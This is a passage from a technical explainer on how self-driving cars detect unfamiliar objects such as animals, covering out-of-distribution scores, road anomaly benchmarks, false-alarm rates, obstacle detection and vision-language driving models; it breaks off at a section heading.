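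According to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*, avoiding a small animal depends on noticing that something is in the road and reacting quickly enough, whatever it looks like. Extra sensors can help a car notice the animal, but they can't guarantee that it reacts in time. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026), says a Waymo car killed a nine-year-old tabby called KitKat late one night in 2025. Lidar works in the dark, so darkness alone is a poor explanation. The report does not establish whether the cat was hidden from the sensors, the software dismissed it, or it moved too late for any car to stop.

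The same article describes a collision in Austin in September 2025, which Tesla reported to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. A Model Y in the robotaxi service hit a dog that had run into the road, and the dog ran off, apparently unhurt. A collision with a dog that runs out at the last moment suggests that the car failed to act in time, but without the car's sensor log, nobody outside Tesla can tell when the software first detected the dog.

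Potter reports that the regulator is also investigating 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over crashes in poor visibility that involved Full Self-Driving, the company's driver-assistance software. According to 凤凰网, the central question is whether the camera system can detect hazards effectively when visibility is bad. The inquiry concerns customers' cars, which a driver must supervise. It covers hazards in general, so it is relevant to animals but is not evidence about them.

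Waymo's and Tesla's records on animals are too thin to compare. *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’* (Price, 2026) reports that Musk used the phrase on 12 October 2026 while promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night. Waymo has roughly 4,000 driverless cars that operate around the clock. Popa put Tesla's Austin fleet at about 17 in August, and it stops before midnight. Because Waymo has over 200 times as many cars and operates during all the hours when cats are hardest to see, it would be expected to hit more pets even if each of its cars were much better at avoiding them. A fair comparison would need the number of animals each fleet struck per kilometre, at the same hours and on similar streets.

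## Can the model detect that an input is unfamiliar?

A network without a kangaroo class can never output "kangaroo", but the numbers it computes may still show that the input is unusual. A supervisor, or run-time monitor, is a component that monitors a model in use and flags inputs or outputs that the rest of the system should not rely on. Most calculate a strangeness score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. These scores have improved greatly on public road benchmarks since 2021. It is much less certain that they would work in a moving car, because strange objects, which are common in the benchmarks, are very rare on roads.

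### Five ways to score strangeness

The simplest score, one minus the largest softmax share, is known as maximum softmax probability:

s(x) = 1 − maxₖ pₖ(x)

It needs no extra training, and Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, still rate it as highly competitive on whole images. (They are a different group from the cassowary researchers.) But softmax discards the overall level of the logits. The energy score keeps it:

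energy(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

A higher energy means a less familiar input. In the earlier example, logits of 6, 3 and 2 gave the pedestrian class a probability of 93.6%, and so did logits of 1, −2 and −3. Their energies are −6.07 and −1.07, so the energy score separates two inputs that have the same softmax probabilities.

The Mahalanobis score uses the network's features instead of its logits. Engineers first calculate the average features μ of each class in the training images, and a covariance matrix Σ that records how much the features normally vary. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that normal variation:

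s(x) = min over classes c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

Here e(x) is the feature list of the new image. Suppose two features vary independently, one with a variance of 4 and the other with a variance of 0.25. An image 2 units from the average on the first feature scores 1, while an image 2 units away on the second scores 16. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis with Volvo Cars, reports that plain distance between features flagged pictures of animals. Its street scenes came only from a simulator, and the animal pictures were unrelated to those scenes, which makes the pictures much easier to flag than a deer on a road.

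Engineers can add any of these scores to a finished network. Training on sample outliers, also called outlier exposure, changes the network itself by adding a second term to the loss:

loss = cross-entropy on familiar images + α × cross-entropy between the network's shares and equal shares on outlier images

The weight α sets how much outliers count in the training loss. With three classes, predicted probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7% on an outlier give a loss of 2.40, while equal probabilities give the minimum loss of 1.10. Training therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities on outliers. For road scenes, researchers usually create outliers by cutting objects out of images in a collection such as COCO and pasting them into Cityscapes street scenes.

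The fifth method suits newer segmentation networks such as Mask2Former, which proposes around 100 masks (patches of pixels) and gives each one a set of class probabilities. A pixel is strange if no confident mask claims it. Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, describe one version:

s(pixel) = minᵢ (1 − mᵢ × maxₖ cᵢₖ)

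Here mᵢ is the probability that mask i covers the pixel, cᵢₖ is the probability that the mask shows class k, and the minimum includes only masks whose top class passes a confidence threshold, such as 0.7. If a road mask with 98% confidence covers a road pixel with probability 0.99, the pixel scores 0.03. If the same mask covers a kangaroo pixel with probability 0.1, and a "person" mask with 80% confidence covers it with probability 0.3, the kangaroo pixel scores 0.76. RbA ("rejected by all") is the best-known method of this kind. Scoring whole masks tends to mark an object as one patch, whereas scoring each pixel separately often leaves specks all over the image.

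None of these scores can flag an object that a box detector misses, because the detector scores only the boxes it draws. When Montoya and colleagues counted the unknown objects, the methods they tested correctly identified about 14% of those that resembled the training classes and only 3 to 9% of the least similar ones. Segmentation avoids this problem by scoring every pixel, and the main road benchmarks use it.

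### What the road benchmarks count as an anomaly

Each benchmark for anomaly segmentation separates known from unknown objects differently. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced the most widely used one, which has two tracks and withholds the labels so that nobody can tune a method to them. A kangaroo in a field beside the road counts in the anomaly track but is ignored in the obstacle track, which covers only the road surface. The obstacle track also includes known objects, because a car has to avoid them too.

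Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues built ISSU from images of Indian roads (*A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*). Lidar datasets include STU ("Spotting the Unexpected", 2025) and a newer one from Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (*DriveOSS*, 2026).

| Benchmark | Data | What counts as an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 100 photographs from the web | Anything outside the 19 Cityscapes classes, anywhere in the scene, including animals |
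| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 327 photographs from Switzerland and Germany, some in snow or at night | Any object on the road, such as a stuffed toy, a sleigh or a tree stump |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | Real German streets in clear weather | Small objects outside the Cityscapes classes |
| Fishyscapes Static | Cityscapes images | Objects pasted in from Pascal VOC, a general photo collection |
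| ISSU | Indian streets, some in rain or low light | Objects outside the 19 classes, on the road or within 2 metres of it, including animals, potholes and traffic cones |
| STU | Lidar and cameras, clear daytime | Unknown physical obstacles that could cause a collision or block the way |
| DriveOSS | Lidar and six cameras, in sun, cloud, rain, snow and darkness | Objects outside 19 known classes, on or right beside the drivable surface |

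These definitions depend on judgement about which objects should count as anomalies. Auto-rickshaws are not among the 19 classes, but Laskar and colleagues left them out of the scoring because they are so common in India. Yan and colleagues did the same with bus shelters and benches that stand permanently off the road. Their list of anomalies includes cardboard boxes, office chairs, ladders and shopping carts but no animals, so a good score on DriveOSS would be little evidence that a model can detect a deer as unfamiliar.

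### Results in 2021 and 2026

Researchers usually compare methods by average precision (AP). Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an anomaly, and AP averages precision as the threshold falls and the method flags more of the anomalous pixels. Random scores would get an AP of about 14% on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track and 0.3% on its obstacle track, because those are the shares of evaluated pixels that are anomalous.

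The next table gives AP (higher is better), then FPR95 (lower is better), both in percent. The 2021 figures come from Chan and colleagues. The 2026 figures come from *LARAD*, in which Mu, Chen and Xu compare their own method with others.

| Benchmark | Maximum softmax probability, 2021 | Highest AP in 2021 | Highest AP from a 2026 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | 28.0 / 72.0 | 85.5 / 15.0 | 96.6 / 2.5 |
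| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacle track | 15.7 / 16.6 | 85.1 / 0.8 | 90.6 / 0.07 |
| Fishyscapes LostAndFound | 5.6 / 40.5 | 64.9 / 30.9 | 93.6 / 0.5 |

The plain softmax score did badly on all three, and Mahalanobis was even worse on the anomaly track, with an AP of 20%. A network trained on sample outliers won both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks in 2021. LARAD, the 2026 leader on those tracks, also trains on outliers. Mu and colleagues added more than 6,000 training images in which they moved ordinary roadside objects, such as rubbish bins, onto the road. A traffic cone looks the same on the pavement as in the lane, so the network has to learn that the cone's position makes it a hazard.

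No method is best on every benchmark. On the obstacle track, the slightly older MultiShiftSeg has an AP of 95.3%, higher than LARAD's. LARAD reaches only 77.8% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, which Mu and colleagues attribute to the many tiny, isolated obstacles there. LARAD also wrongly flagged a carriage and some distant mountains, neither of which resembled its training scenes.

Even an FPR95 of 2.5% can mean many falsely flagged pixels. In a 1280 × 720 image from the anomaly track, it means about 19,000 on average, roughly three times the area of the kangaroo in the earlier example (60 by 100 pixels). The obstacle track's 0.07% is far better, at fewer than 600 pixels in a larger image.

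Pixel scores can also stay high when a model misses objects, because one large animal close to the camera covers more pixels than a dozen small ones. Chan and colleagues counted objects instead, requiring an overlap of at least half. By that count, the 2021 winner on the anomaly track missed 115 of 262 objects and marked 421 false patches. They warn that the benchmark can't be used to certify a system as fit for the road.

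Lidar methods are much further behind. On STU's validation data, *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) reports an AP of 35.7% and an FPR95 of 10.6% for a method that uses camera images to adjust the lidar features slightly. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison had an AP of 27.5%. Training the underlying lidar network as well raised AP to 40.0%, but it also raised FPR95 to 51.8%. On DriveOSS, the highest AP among the methods Yan and colleagues tested was 12.6%, and the method that reached it had an FPR95 of 100%, meaning that it had to flag every familiar point to catch 95% of the unknown ones.

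Their results also show that a score can work well with one network and poorly with another. RbA reached an AUROC of 0.90 with one lidar network and 0.51 with another. Maximum softmax probability ranged from 0.26 to 0.79. At 0.26, it usually ranked unknown objects as more familiar than known ones.

### New objects and new places

An Indian street can be unfamiliar in two ways at once to a network trained on Cityscapes. It may contain a new kind of object, such as a cow, and the street itself looks very different from the mostly German streets in the training images. Most benchmarks cannot separate the two effects, because their test images come from different places than the training images.

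To isolate the effect of the training data, Laskar and colleagues trained one set of models on 3,436 Indian images without anomalies and another on Cityscapes, then tested both on the same 980 Indian images. The unknown objects were identical in the two tests, so any difference in the results had to come from the training.

RbA, trained with sample outliers, had an FPR95 of 3.9% when its main training set was Indian streets and 80.7% when it was Cityscapes. Its AP fell from 79.1% to 56.4%. For UNO, another mask-based method, FPR95 rose from 3.0% to 92.9%. The two training sets also differ in camera and in some labelling rules, so the change of place may not explain all of the difference, but it probably explains much of it.

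At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar pixels, UNO still caught 96.9% of anomalous pixels when trained on Indian data and 79.1% when trained on Cityscapes. The Cityscapes model has a very high FPR95 (the share of familiar pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of anomalous pixels) because it gives the hardest anomalies scores no higher than the street's. Catching them therefore requires flagging almost every pixel.

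Changing the camera or the lighting had similar effects. On video from a cheaper dashboard camera, the Indian-trained RbA's FPR95 rose from 3.9% to 29.4%. On the original camera, it was 3.4% by day and 74.4% in low light. Small objects were difficult to detect in any conditions. On a measure that counts whole objects, RbA scored 71 out of 100 for large anomalies and 12 for the smallest.

Restricting the search to the road surface helped some methods a lot. PixOOD, which scores pixels, had an FPR95 on the road of 4.3% after training on Indian data and 5.1% after training on Cityscapes. Laskar and colleagues suggest this is because roads look much the same everywhere. But RbA's FPR95 on the same task still rose from 1.7% to 68.9%, so restricting the search does not make every method reliable.

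An alarm that covers an entire Indian street is correct in a sense, because the street is unfamiliar to a model trained in Germany. It could warn an operator that the car has left the conditions the model was trained for, but it can't help locate a cow on that street. If a supervisor raises the same alarm for covariate shift (the unfamiliar street) and semantic shift (the cow), the planner can't use it to choose between braking, slowing down and handing over control.

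### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one frame in 100,000 contains an unknown object, and a supervisor catches 95% of those frames while wrongly flagging 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 frames it raises 0.95 correct alarms on average, and about 5,000 false ones:

share of alarms that are correct = (0.95 × 0.00001) / (0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.99999) ≈ 1 in 5,300

At 10 frames a second, a supervisor that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary frames raises about 1,800 false alarms an hour, while a frame with an unknown object appears once every 2.8 hours on average. If the supervisor catches 95% of unknown objects, it could wrongly flag only about one ordinary frame in 105,000 for half its alarms to be correct. At the 5% false-alarm rate, catching every unknown object would hardly change the share of correct alarms, because nearly all the alarms come from ordinary frames.

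The benchmark figures cannot be used directly in this calculation because they count pixels. A method that wrongly flags 2.5% of pixels could flag a few in every frame. The share of frames with a false alarm depends on how large a flagged patch must be to trigger an alarm.

The STU benchmark shows this problem in real data. Zhang and colleagues evaluated their method on 193.9 million lidar points, of which 87,499 were anomalous. It has an AUROC of 0.97, but at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous points, it also flags 20.55 million normal ones, so only about one flagged point in 250 is correct. Each scan has an average of about 10,500 false points and 45 anomalous ones. Nearly all of the false points lie on the road surface, where it is most dangerous for a planner to ignore them. Anomalies are also far more common in STU, which was built around them, than in ordinary driving.

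Tracking over time can remove many false alarms. Suppose the supervisor raises an alarm only after five flagged frames in a row. If its mistakes were independent from one frame to the next, the chance of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million, and false alarms would fall from 1,800 an hour to about one every 90 hours. An object in view for three seconds would appear in 30 frames, which gives plenty of chances for five consecutive detections.

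But mistakes in consecutive video frames are correlated. A distant mountain that looks strange in one frame will look just as strange in the next. If each false alarm lasts two seconds, the 1,800 flagged frames form 90 separate episodes an hour, and the five-frame rule removes none of them. Misses persist in the same way, because a deer that is too faint in one frame is probably too faint in the next five. Waiting for the fifth frame also takes 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 10 metres.

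The cassowary sign in Queensland shows that combining evidence can work. It had so many images to check that even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would have meant 5,600 false detections a day, but it had slightly less than one. That system had a fixed view, several cameras and one target species it had trained on. A moving car looking for anything unfamiliar has none of these advantages, and the main benchmarks provide little evidence about how well tracking would work for it. DriveOSS scores single frames, and ISSU includes short clips but has labels for only about one frame in nineteen. Yan and Elger mention a newer video benchmark of photorealistic simulated scenes that also measures delay and whether the output stays consistent over time.

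The tolerable false-alarm rate depends on what the alarm triggers. If the supervisor only saves footage for engineers to review, a 5% false-alarm rate means storing an extra 5% of frames, which is manageable. If the supervisor applies the brakes, even 90 false-alarm episodes an hour would make the car undrivable and endanger anyone behind it.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

A supervisor is supposed to determine whether an input comes from a different distribution, but Li and colleagues argue that common scores measure something else, which is a deeper problem than false alarms. The Mahalanobis score measures how far the input's features are from those seen in training, while softmax and energy scores measure how sure the network is about which listed class to choose. An unfamiliar animal can have ordinary features and receive a confident label, so these scores can miss it.

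In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely above chance. A network can learn to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning anything that distinguishes a cat from a dog, and a score calculated from its features cannot use information that those features leave out. The familiarity hypothesis also predicts this failure.

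Larger networks lose less of the information that separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones. To measure how much is still missing, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both kinds of image, which gives it an advantage no real supervisor has. Even with features from DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was more than five percentage points below perfect on the hardest test. A score that uses only those features is unlikely to do better.

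The scores can also mark a familiar input as unfamiliar. Some ImageNet photographs have several correct labels because they show several things. Networks are unsure about these photographs, and the scores separated them from pictures of unlisted classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6. On the road, a network may be unable to decide whether someone pushing a bicycle is a "person" or a "rider", although both classes are on its list.

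Li and colleagues do not think the usual fixes solve this. In one test they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "other" class made of cups and skyscrapers. The network put bottles and cans in "other" but not hamsters, which are closer to porcupines. In a separate test, outlier exposure reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by more than 10%. In a road model, outlier exposure could therefore make a kangaroo easier to flag but a deer at night harder to recognise.

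A model trained on only three classes is arguably an extreme case. Dietterich and Guyer found that training on extra classes makes new ones easier to flag, and Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps. LARAD is built on a pretrained network, DINOv2. A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is unfamiliar can also be useful if it usually gives the same result as one that does, and an AP of 96.6% on real photographs is good evidence of that usefulness.

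The results from India are evidence that the scores do not really detect unknown objects, because RbA's false positives increased twentyfold when only its training streets changed. Li and colleagues go too far in treating the whole approach as misconceived, but they are right that its success depends on which features training happened to produce, and nobody chose those features to detect unfamiliar objects such as camels.

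### Catching errors instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, object to the goal. What matters for safety, they argue, is whether the model is wrong, and a supervisor should be judged by how well it catches errors. They call the set of inputs that a model f gets right its scope:

D_f = {x : f(x) = correct answer for x}

An ideal supervisor flags every input outside D_f, the set of inputs the model gets right, and none inside it. Unlike the training distribution, D_f has a definite boundary. Guérin and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose accuracy falls from 94% on normal images to 80% when they raise the brightness to level 2, 55% at level 3 and 38% at level 4. The images don't stop belonging to the training distribution at any obvious point, but we can easily check whether the classifier was right about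 any labelled image.

Even a perfect novelty detector can miss errors and raise needless alarms, because a model can fail on a familiar input, such as a pedestrian in plain daylight, and correctly handle an unfamiliar one, such as a deer at dusk. Suppose a car records 1,000 frames. In 950 of them the conditions are familiar and the model errs 2% of the time, making 19 errors. In the other 50 the conditions are unfamiliar and it errs 40% of the time, making 20 errors. A perfect novelty detector, with an AUROC of 1, flags all 50 unfamiliar frames. It catches 20 of the 39 errors, misses the other 19 and raises 30 needless alarms.

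Guérin and colleagues tested six supervisors on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two networks. They conclude that excellent results at detecting novelty can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking supervisors by these results does not identify the one that catches the most errors.

The objection has less force for new classes, as its proponents acknowledge. A classifier with no kangaroo class cannot classify a kangaroo correctly, so novelty always means error on those inputs. A novelty score still misses the model's mistakes on familiar animals, but it measures the right thing when the animal is new. Their proposal is also easy to adopt because it keeps the existing scores and changes only how researchers evaluate them.

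For a car, though, "wrong label" is too crude a definition of error. A moose labelled "pedestrian" is outside the model's scope by this definition, and an ideal supervisor would reject the output. But if the system discards the box, it loses the one piece of information that would have made the car brake. The filter that Wu and colleagues tested avoids this by changing the label and keeping the box.

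## Doing without a fixed list of classes

Many of the failures described so far start with a class list written before training. Two strong arguments support doing without one, though each works for only part of the problem. The first is that a car need not identify an animal to brake for it, since anything solid in the lane is a reason to stop. The second is that models trained on internet-scale images and text can already recognize a kangaroo, so nobody has to add it to a list.

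### Braking for an object without a name

Class-agnostic obstacle detection means detecting that something is on the road without identifying it. The simplest version uses lidar and needs no training. Software fits a surface to the road and deletes the lidar points on or just above it. It then clusters the remaining points, joining any two that are closer than, say, half a metre, and draws a box around each cluster with enough points. A kangaroo and a fallen mattress both become boxes with a position and a size, and comparing successive scans gives their speed.

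This method has no class list to fall outside, but it does need enough points. Suppose a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. For an object of width w and height h at distance d, all in metres:

points per scan ≈ w × h / (d² × 0.0035 × 0.0070)

The two decimals are the beam spacings in radians. At 57 metres, the stopping distance from 90 km/h in the earlier calculation, a kangaroo half a metre wide and 1.5 metres tall returns about nine points. A cat 40 cm long and 25 cm tall returns about one, which no clustering program can distinguish from noise. At 50 km/h the same car stops in about 21 metres, and at that distance the cat also returns about nine points. But if the software deletes everything within 20 cm of the road surface, only the top 5 cm of the cat remains, which is about two points. Lowering that cut-off keeps more of the points from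 the cat, but also more from bumps in the road.

Clustering therefore works well for large animals but poorly for small animals at speed. It also helps only if the rest of the system uses its output. In the Fail2Drive simulator tests, a learned model did not respond to objects blocking the lane, even though they were plainly visible in its lidar data.

Occupancy prediction does a similar job with a neural network, often from cameras alone. The network divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels, perhaps 20 cm across. It extracts features from the images, uses estimated depth to place them in this grid, and marks each voxel as empty or filled. Most versions also give each filled voxel a class. Unlike clustering, the network also makes predictions for space that no sensor can see, such as the far side of a parked van.

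A planner that ignores the classes and avoids every filled voxel still depends on the occupancy network's training distribution, because people train these networks on labelled scenes. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to flag unknown objects in voxel grids and reached an AUROC of only 0.655, measured within a 1.2-metre radius. Their follow-up, *ProOOD* (2026), shows that the earlier method mistook a piece of clothing for a bicyclist. They attribute such errors to networks forcing unknown objects into rare known classes.

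That mistake is harmless for braking, because a voxel labelled "bicyclist" is still filled. Labelling an animal's voxels "road" or "empty" would be much worse. The same paper reports that networks tend to assign ambiguous regions to the most common classes, which in street scenes include road. Its remedy raises the area under the precision-recall curve for unknown objects by 19 points on one benchmark. But part of the remedy fills hidden space with the typical features of known classes, so the list still affects what the network predicts behind the van. A planner would need to know how often an unknown animal is missing from the grid altogether, and neither AUROC nor precision measures that.

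Even if a system detects occupied space perfectly, the right response can depend on what the object is. Suppose a deer and a rubbish bin are both two metres from the edge of the lane. A system without classes detects two stationary boxes, and if it predicts their motion from their current speed, it will predict that neither enters the road. But the deer can bound into the lane in a fraction of a second. A car that slowed for every stationary object near the road would crawl past every bin, and one that slowed for none would lose its best chance of avoiding the deer. Once the deer is in the lane, its class hardly matters, but class still matters for some other objects there, since hard braking on a motorway makes sense for a rock but not for an empty bag.

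### Choosing the labels after training

Open-vocabulary recognition keeps the names but lets people choose them after training. The best-known model for this is CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training uses a huge collection of pictures with captions, and pushes the embeddings of a picture and its own caption together while pushing mismatched pairs apart. Pictures and text then share one space, and the usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

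similarity = (image embedding · text embedding) / (length of image embedding × length of text embedding)

To classify a picture, an engineer writes a list of candidate names, and the software picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the picture's. The engineer can include a new class, such as "kangaroo", by adding the word to the list, without retraining the model.

These systems still choose from a list of candidate labels, however. Suppose a picture of a kangaroo has a similarity of 0.31 to "kangaroo", 0.24 to "deer" and 0.20 to "pedestrian". The systems commonly divide the similarities by a small constant and apply softmax. With a constant of 0.01, "kangaroo" gets 99.9%. If "kangaroo" is not on the list, "deer" gets 98.2%, for the same reason that an ordinary classifier is overconfident.

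Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They showed six models the same 50,000 photographs twice, once with all 1,000 class names available and once without the correct name. With a threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers from the first round, about half of all accepted answers were errors from the second round. That proportion depends on the even mix of listed and unlisted objects, which real roads don't have. Their counts also imply that between about 53% and 69% of the pictures with no correct name available passed the threshold, and this range does not depend on the mix.

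Adding every noun in the dictionary to the list may not solve this problem. When Miller and colleagues added related words, the models became worse both at naming listed objects and at rejecting unlisted ones. They also tried adding 2,500 nonsense words such as "braxl" to catch objects that matched nothing else. For one model this more than halved the errors on unlisted objects, but it reduced accuracy on listed ones from 76.8% to 68.4%. Newer models have better embeddings, so these percentages are out of date, but models used in this way still need a list.

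Two methods from 2026 use the shared space differently. They give the text encoder only the names of known classes, and treat a poor match with all of them as a sign that an object is unknown. He, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, trained a segmentation network so that its features match CLIP's text embeddings for the 19 Cityscapes classes. Their anomaly score combines three measures of how well a pixel fits its best class:

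score = 1 − (0.7 × network confidence + 0.2 × text match + 0.1 × whole-image match)

Text matching can separate two regions that get the same confidence from the network. Suppose that confidence is only 0.4 for both an odd-looking cloud and a kangaroo, and the whole-image match is 0.3. If the cloud's features match "sky" at 0.9, the cloud scores 0.51. If the kangaroo's best text match is 0.2, it scores 0.65.

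On SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, the method had an FPR95 of 3.5%, against 14.6% for Mask2Anomaly, a similar network without text. That comparison overstates the benefit of text, because ODIN, an older score that uses no language, had 3.6% in the same results. The method improved more clearly on ODIN in average precision, with 95.1% against 91.5%. On the obstacle track, Mask2Anomaly did slightly better than the method. Language seems to help mainly by removing false alarms from sky and vegetation.

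Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2026), in *ALOOD*, applied the idea to lidar. They took a finished lidar detector and trained a small add-on to match each object's features to a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes with its position and size. The unknown objects in their test came from nine nuScenes categories that the detection task leaves out, animals among them. With two versions of the detector, the AUROC was 0.90 and 0.91, only about 0.01 above the plain softmax score. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar objects, 37% and 39% of unknown ones also passed as familiar, compared with 45% and 46% for softmax. (This is the reverse of the FPR95 convention used for the road anomalies.)

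The car can store the text embeddings in advance, so the add-on takes little time to run. But like the earlier scores for box detectors, it cannot flag a deer that the detector misses.

### Driving models that reason in language

Some newer models also use language to decide how to drive. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and outputs a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes one that plans about six seconds ahead. The model's training examples link something visible to a decision, such as slowing down because a pedestrian is crossing, and leave out vague advice to be careful.

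The model planned up to 12% more accurately on difficult cases than a version that output only paths. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Accuracy also rose steadily as NVIDIA enlarged the model from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. These results cover difficult driving in general, and NVIDIA does not report a separate figure for animals.

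*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan et al., 2026) splits the work between two models. One examines the scene and writes an instruction, such as to slow down and edge left around a construction site, and the other turns the instruction into a path. In the CARLA simulator, the pair scored 8.04 points higher than SimLingo on 11 kinds of rare situation. SimLingo's language pretraining had not made it robust in the Fail2Drive tests. Across the full benchmark, splitting the work raised the driving score from 85.9 to 88.8, and more detailed instructions with written reasoning raised it to 90.7. Because the training and test drives came from the same simulator, these results are good evidence about rare events but weaker evidence about things the training never contained.

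Reasoning takes time. In its road tests, NVIDIA reports 99 milliseconds from input to path, in which time a car at 90 km/h travels 2.5 metres. In *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) timed the publicly released version on a DGX Spark, an NVIDIA desktop computer, and measured about 4 seconds, or 100 metres of travel at the same speed. The hardware differed and the underlying language model may have too, so the figures do not conflict. At the generation speed they measured, a typical explanation of 11 to 20 tokens (word fragments) takes one to two seconds to write. They also cut the time for six alternative paths from 13.33 to 4.10 seconds, mostly by writing one explanation for all six.

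Gao and colleagues report that their model takes 2.51 seconds per decision, which they did not try to optimise. Their simulated car received 20 decisions a second, which is possible only if the simulation pauses while the model computes. Jeon and colleagues point out that a model this slow could still be useful on a road alongside a fast one. It might recognise a herd at the roadside and slow the car in advance, while the fast model responds if an animal jumps out.

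Distance also limits what these models can detect. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) studied six models with under 4 billion parameters, small enough for common in-car computers. They made pairs of simulated images that differed only in whether a pedestrian was there, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from each model's internal numbers. The classifier was almost always right at 5 to 20 metres but did worse at 30 to 50 metres. A pedestrian 30 metres away was only 49 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel-wide image. The car in the earlier example needs 57 metres to stop, so it would have to detect a deer beyond the longest distance they tested.

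The models were much worse at representing which way a pedestrian was facing, even close up, and a version trained for driving had the same weakness. The direction an animal is facing is one of the most useful things to know about a deer beside the road. But the test used still images, and a model that receives several frames could infer the direction from movement.

An unreliable answer would matter less if the model reported low confidence in it. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) asked five models with up to 10 billion parameters questions about driving images, then added glare, fog, motion blur or a partly covered lens. On questions about nuScenes scenes, Alpamayo 1.5 answered 50.0% correctly with clean images and 43.6% with the lens partly covered. Qwen3.5-9B fell from 42.1% to 29.5% under glare. Even on clean images,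 Alpamayo's uncertainty separated its wrong answers from its right ones with an AUROC of 0.517, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. NVIDIA built Alpamayo mainly to drive, so these questions may understate its ability, but a supervisor could not rely on that confidence score.

These tests did not include the largest current models, which would very probably identify a kangaroo in any clear photograph. The difficulty in using them for driving is getting an answer to the car in time. They can already help when no immediate answer is needed, for instance by labelling recordings to train a smaller model, as the larger server model did for the cassowary sign.

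### What is still closed

With open-vocabulary recognition, the prompts can become the new class list. Richards (2026), in *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, used CLIP to judge whether a road scene is hazardous by comparing its best match among six hazard prompts with its best match among five safe ones. The hazards are a pedestrian, a cyclist, a stopped vehicle, debris, a construction zone and an emergency vehicle. None is an animal, so a scene with a kangaroo triggers a warning only if it matches one of those six better than it matches every safe prompt, such as "a clear road with no obstacles". Motion blur also reversed 24.2% of the verdicts, mostly from hazard to no hazard.

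A model that writes its own description doesn't need a fixed list of classes, but its training corpus is still finite. The internet has plenty of kangaroo photographs, but far fewer show one at night, 60 metres away and half hidden by grass. A larger corpus greatly reduces semantic shift but reduces covariate shift less. Rare species can be a problem even by day, as cassowaries were for the model that labelled the Queensland footage.

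The behaviour a driving model learns may be its most closed part, because its training examples of driving are much narrower than its training pictures and text. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, tested this by removing the camera image from a model with 3 billion parameters. The model still received the car's speed and its motion over the previous three seconds. On recorded drives, the average error in its predicted path rose by only 7.1%, from 31 to 33 centimetres. Most ordinary driving continues what the car was already doing, so a model can imitate it well with little use of the camera.

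The same model then drove in a simulator that stages dangerous encounters. It collided in 76.6% of scenarios with clean images and in 79.3% with no images. The images had some effect, since in one scenario the model slowed for a stationary vehicle with the image but drove on without it. This model is fairly small, and larger ones may depend on their cameras much more. But the experiment shows why recognising a kangaroo is not enough. A model can learn to name the animal from its pretraining pictures, but its driving data may contain no example of a car braking for one.

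## What a test score can say about objects nobody collected

A detector that finds all 300 deer in a test has probably learned to find deer, but it takes statistics to determine how much the result proves and about which animals. Standard methods can set an upper limit on the miss rate for deer, estimate how often new kinds of animal will appear, and use a fleet's accident record to set an upper limit on its death rate. These methods all assume that future encounters come from the same distribution as past ones, which is part of the closed-world assumption.

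### Three hundred deer without a miss

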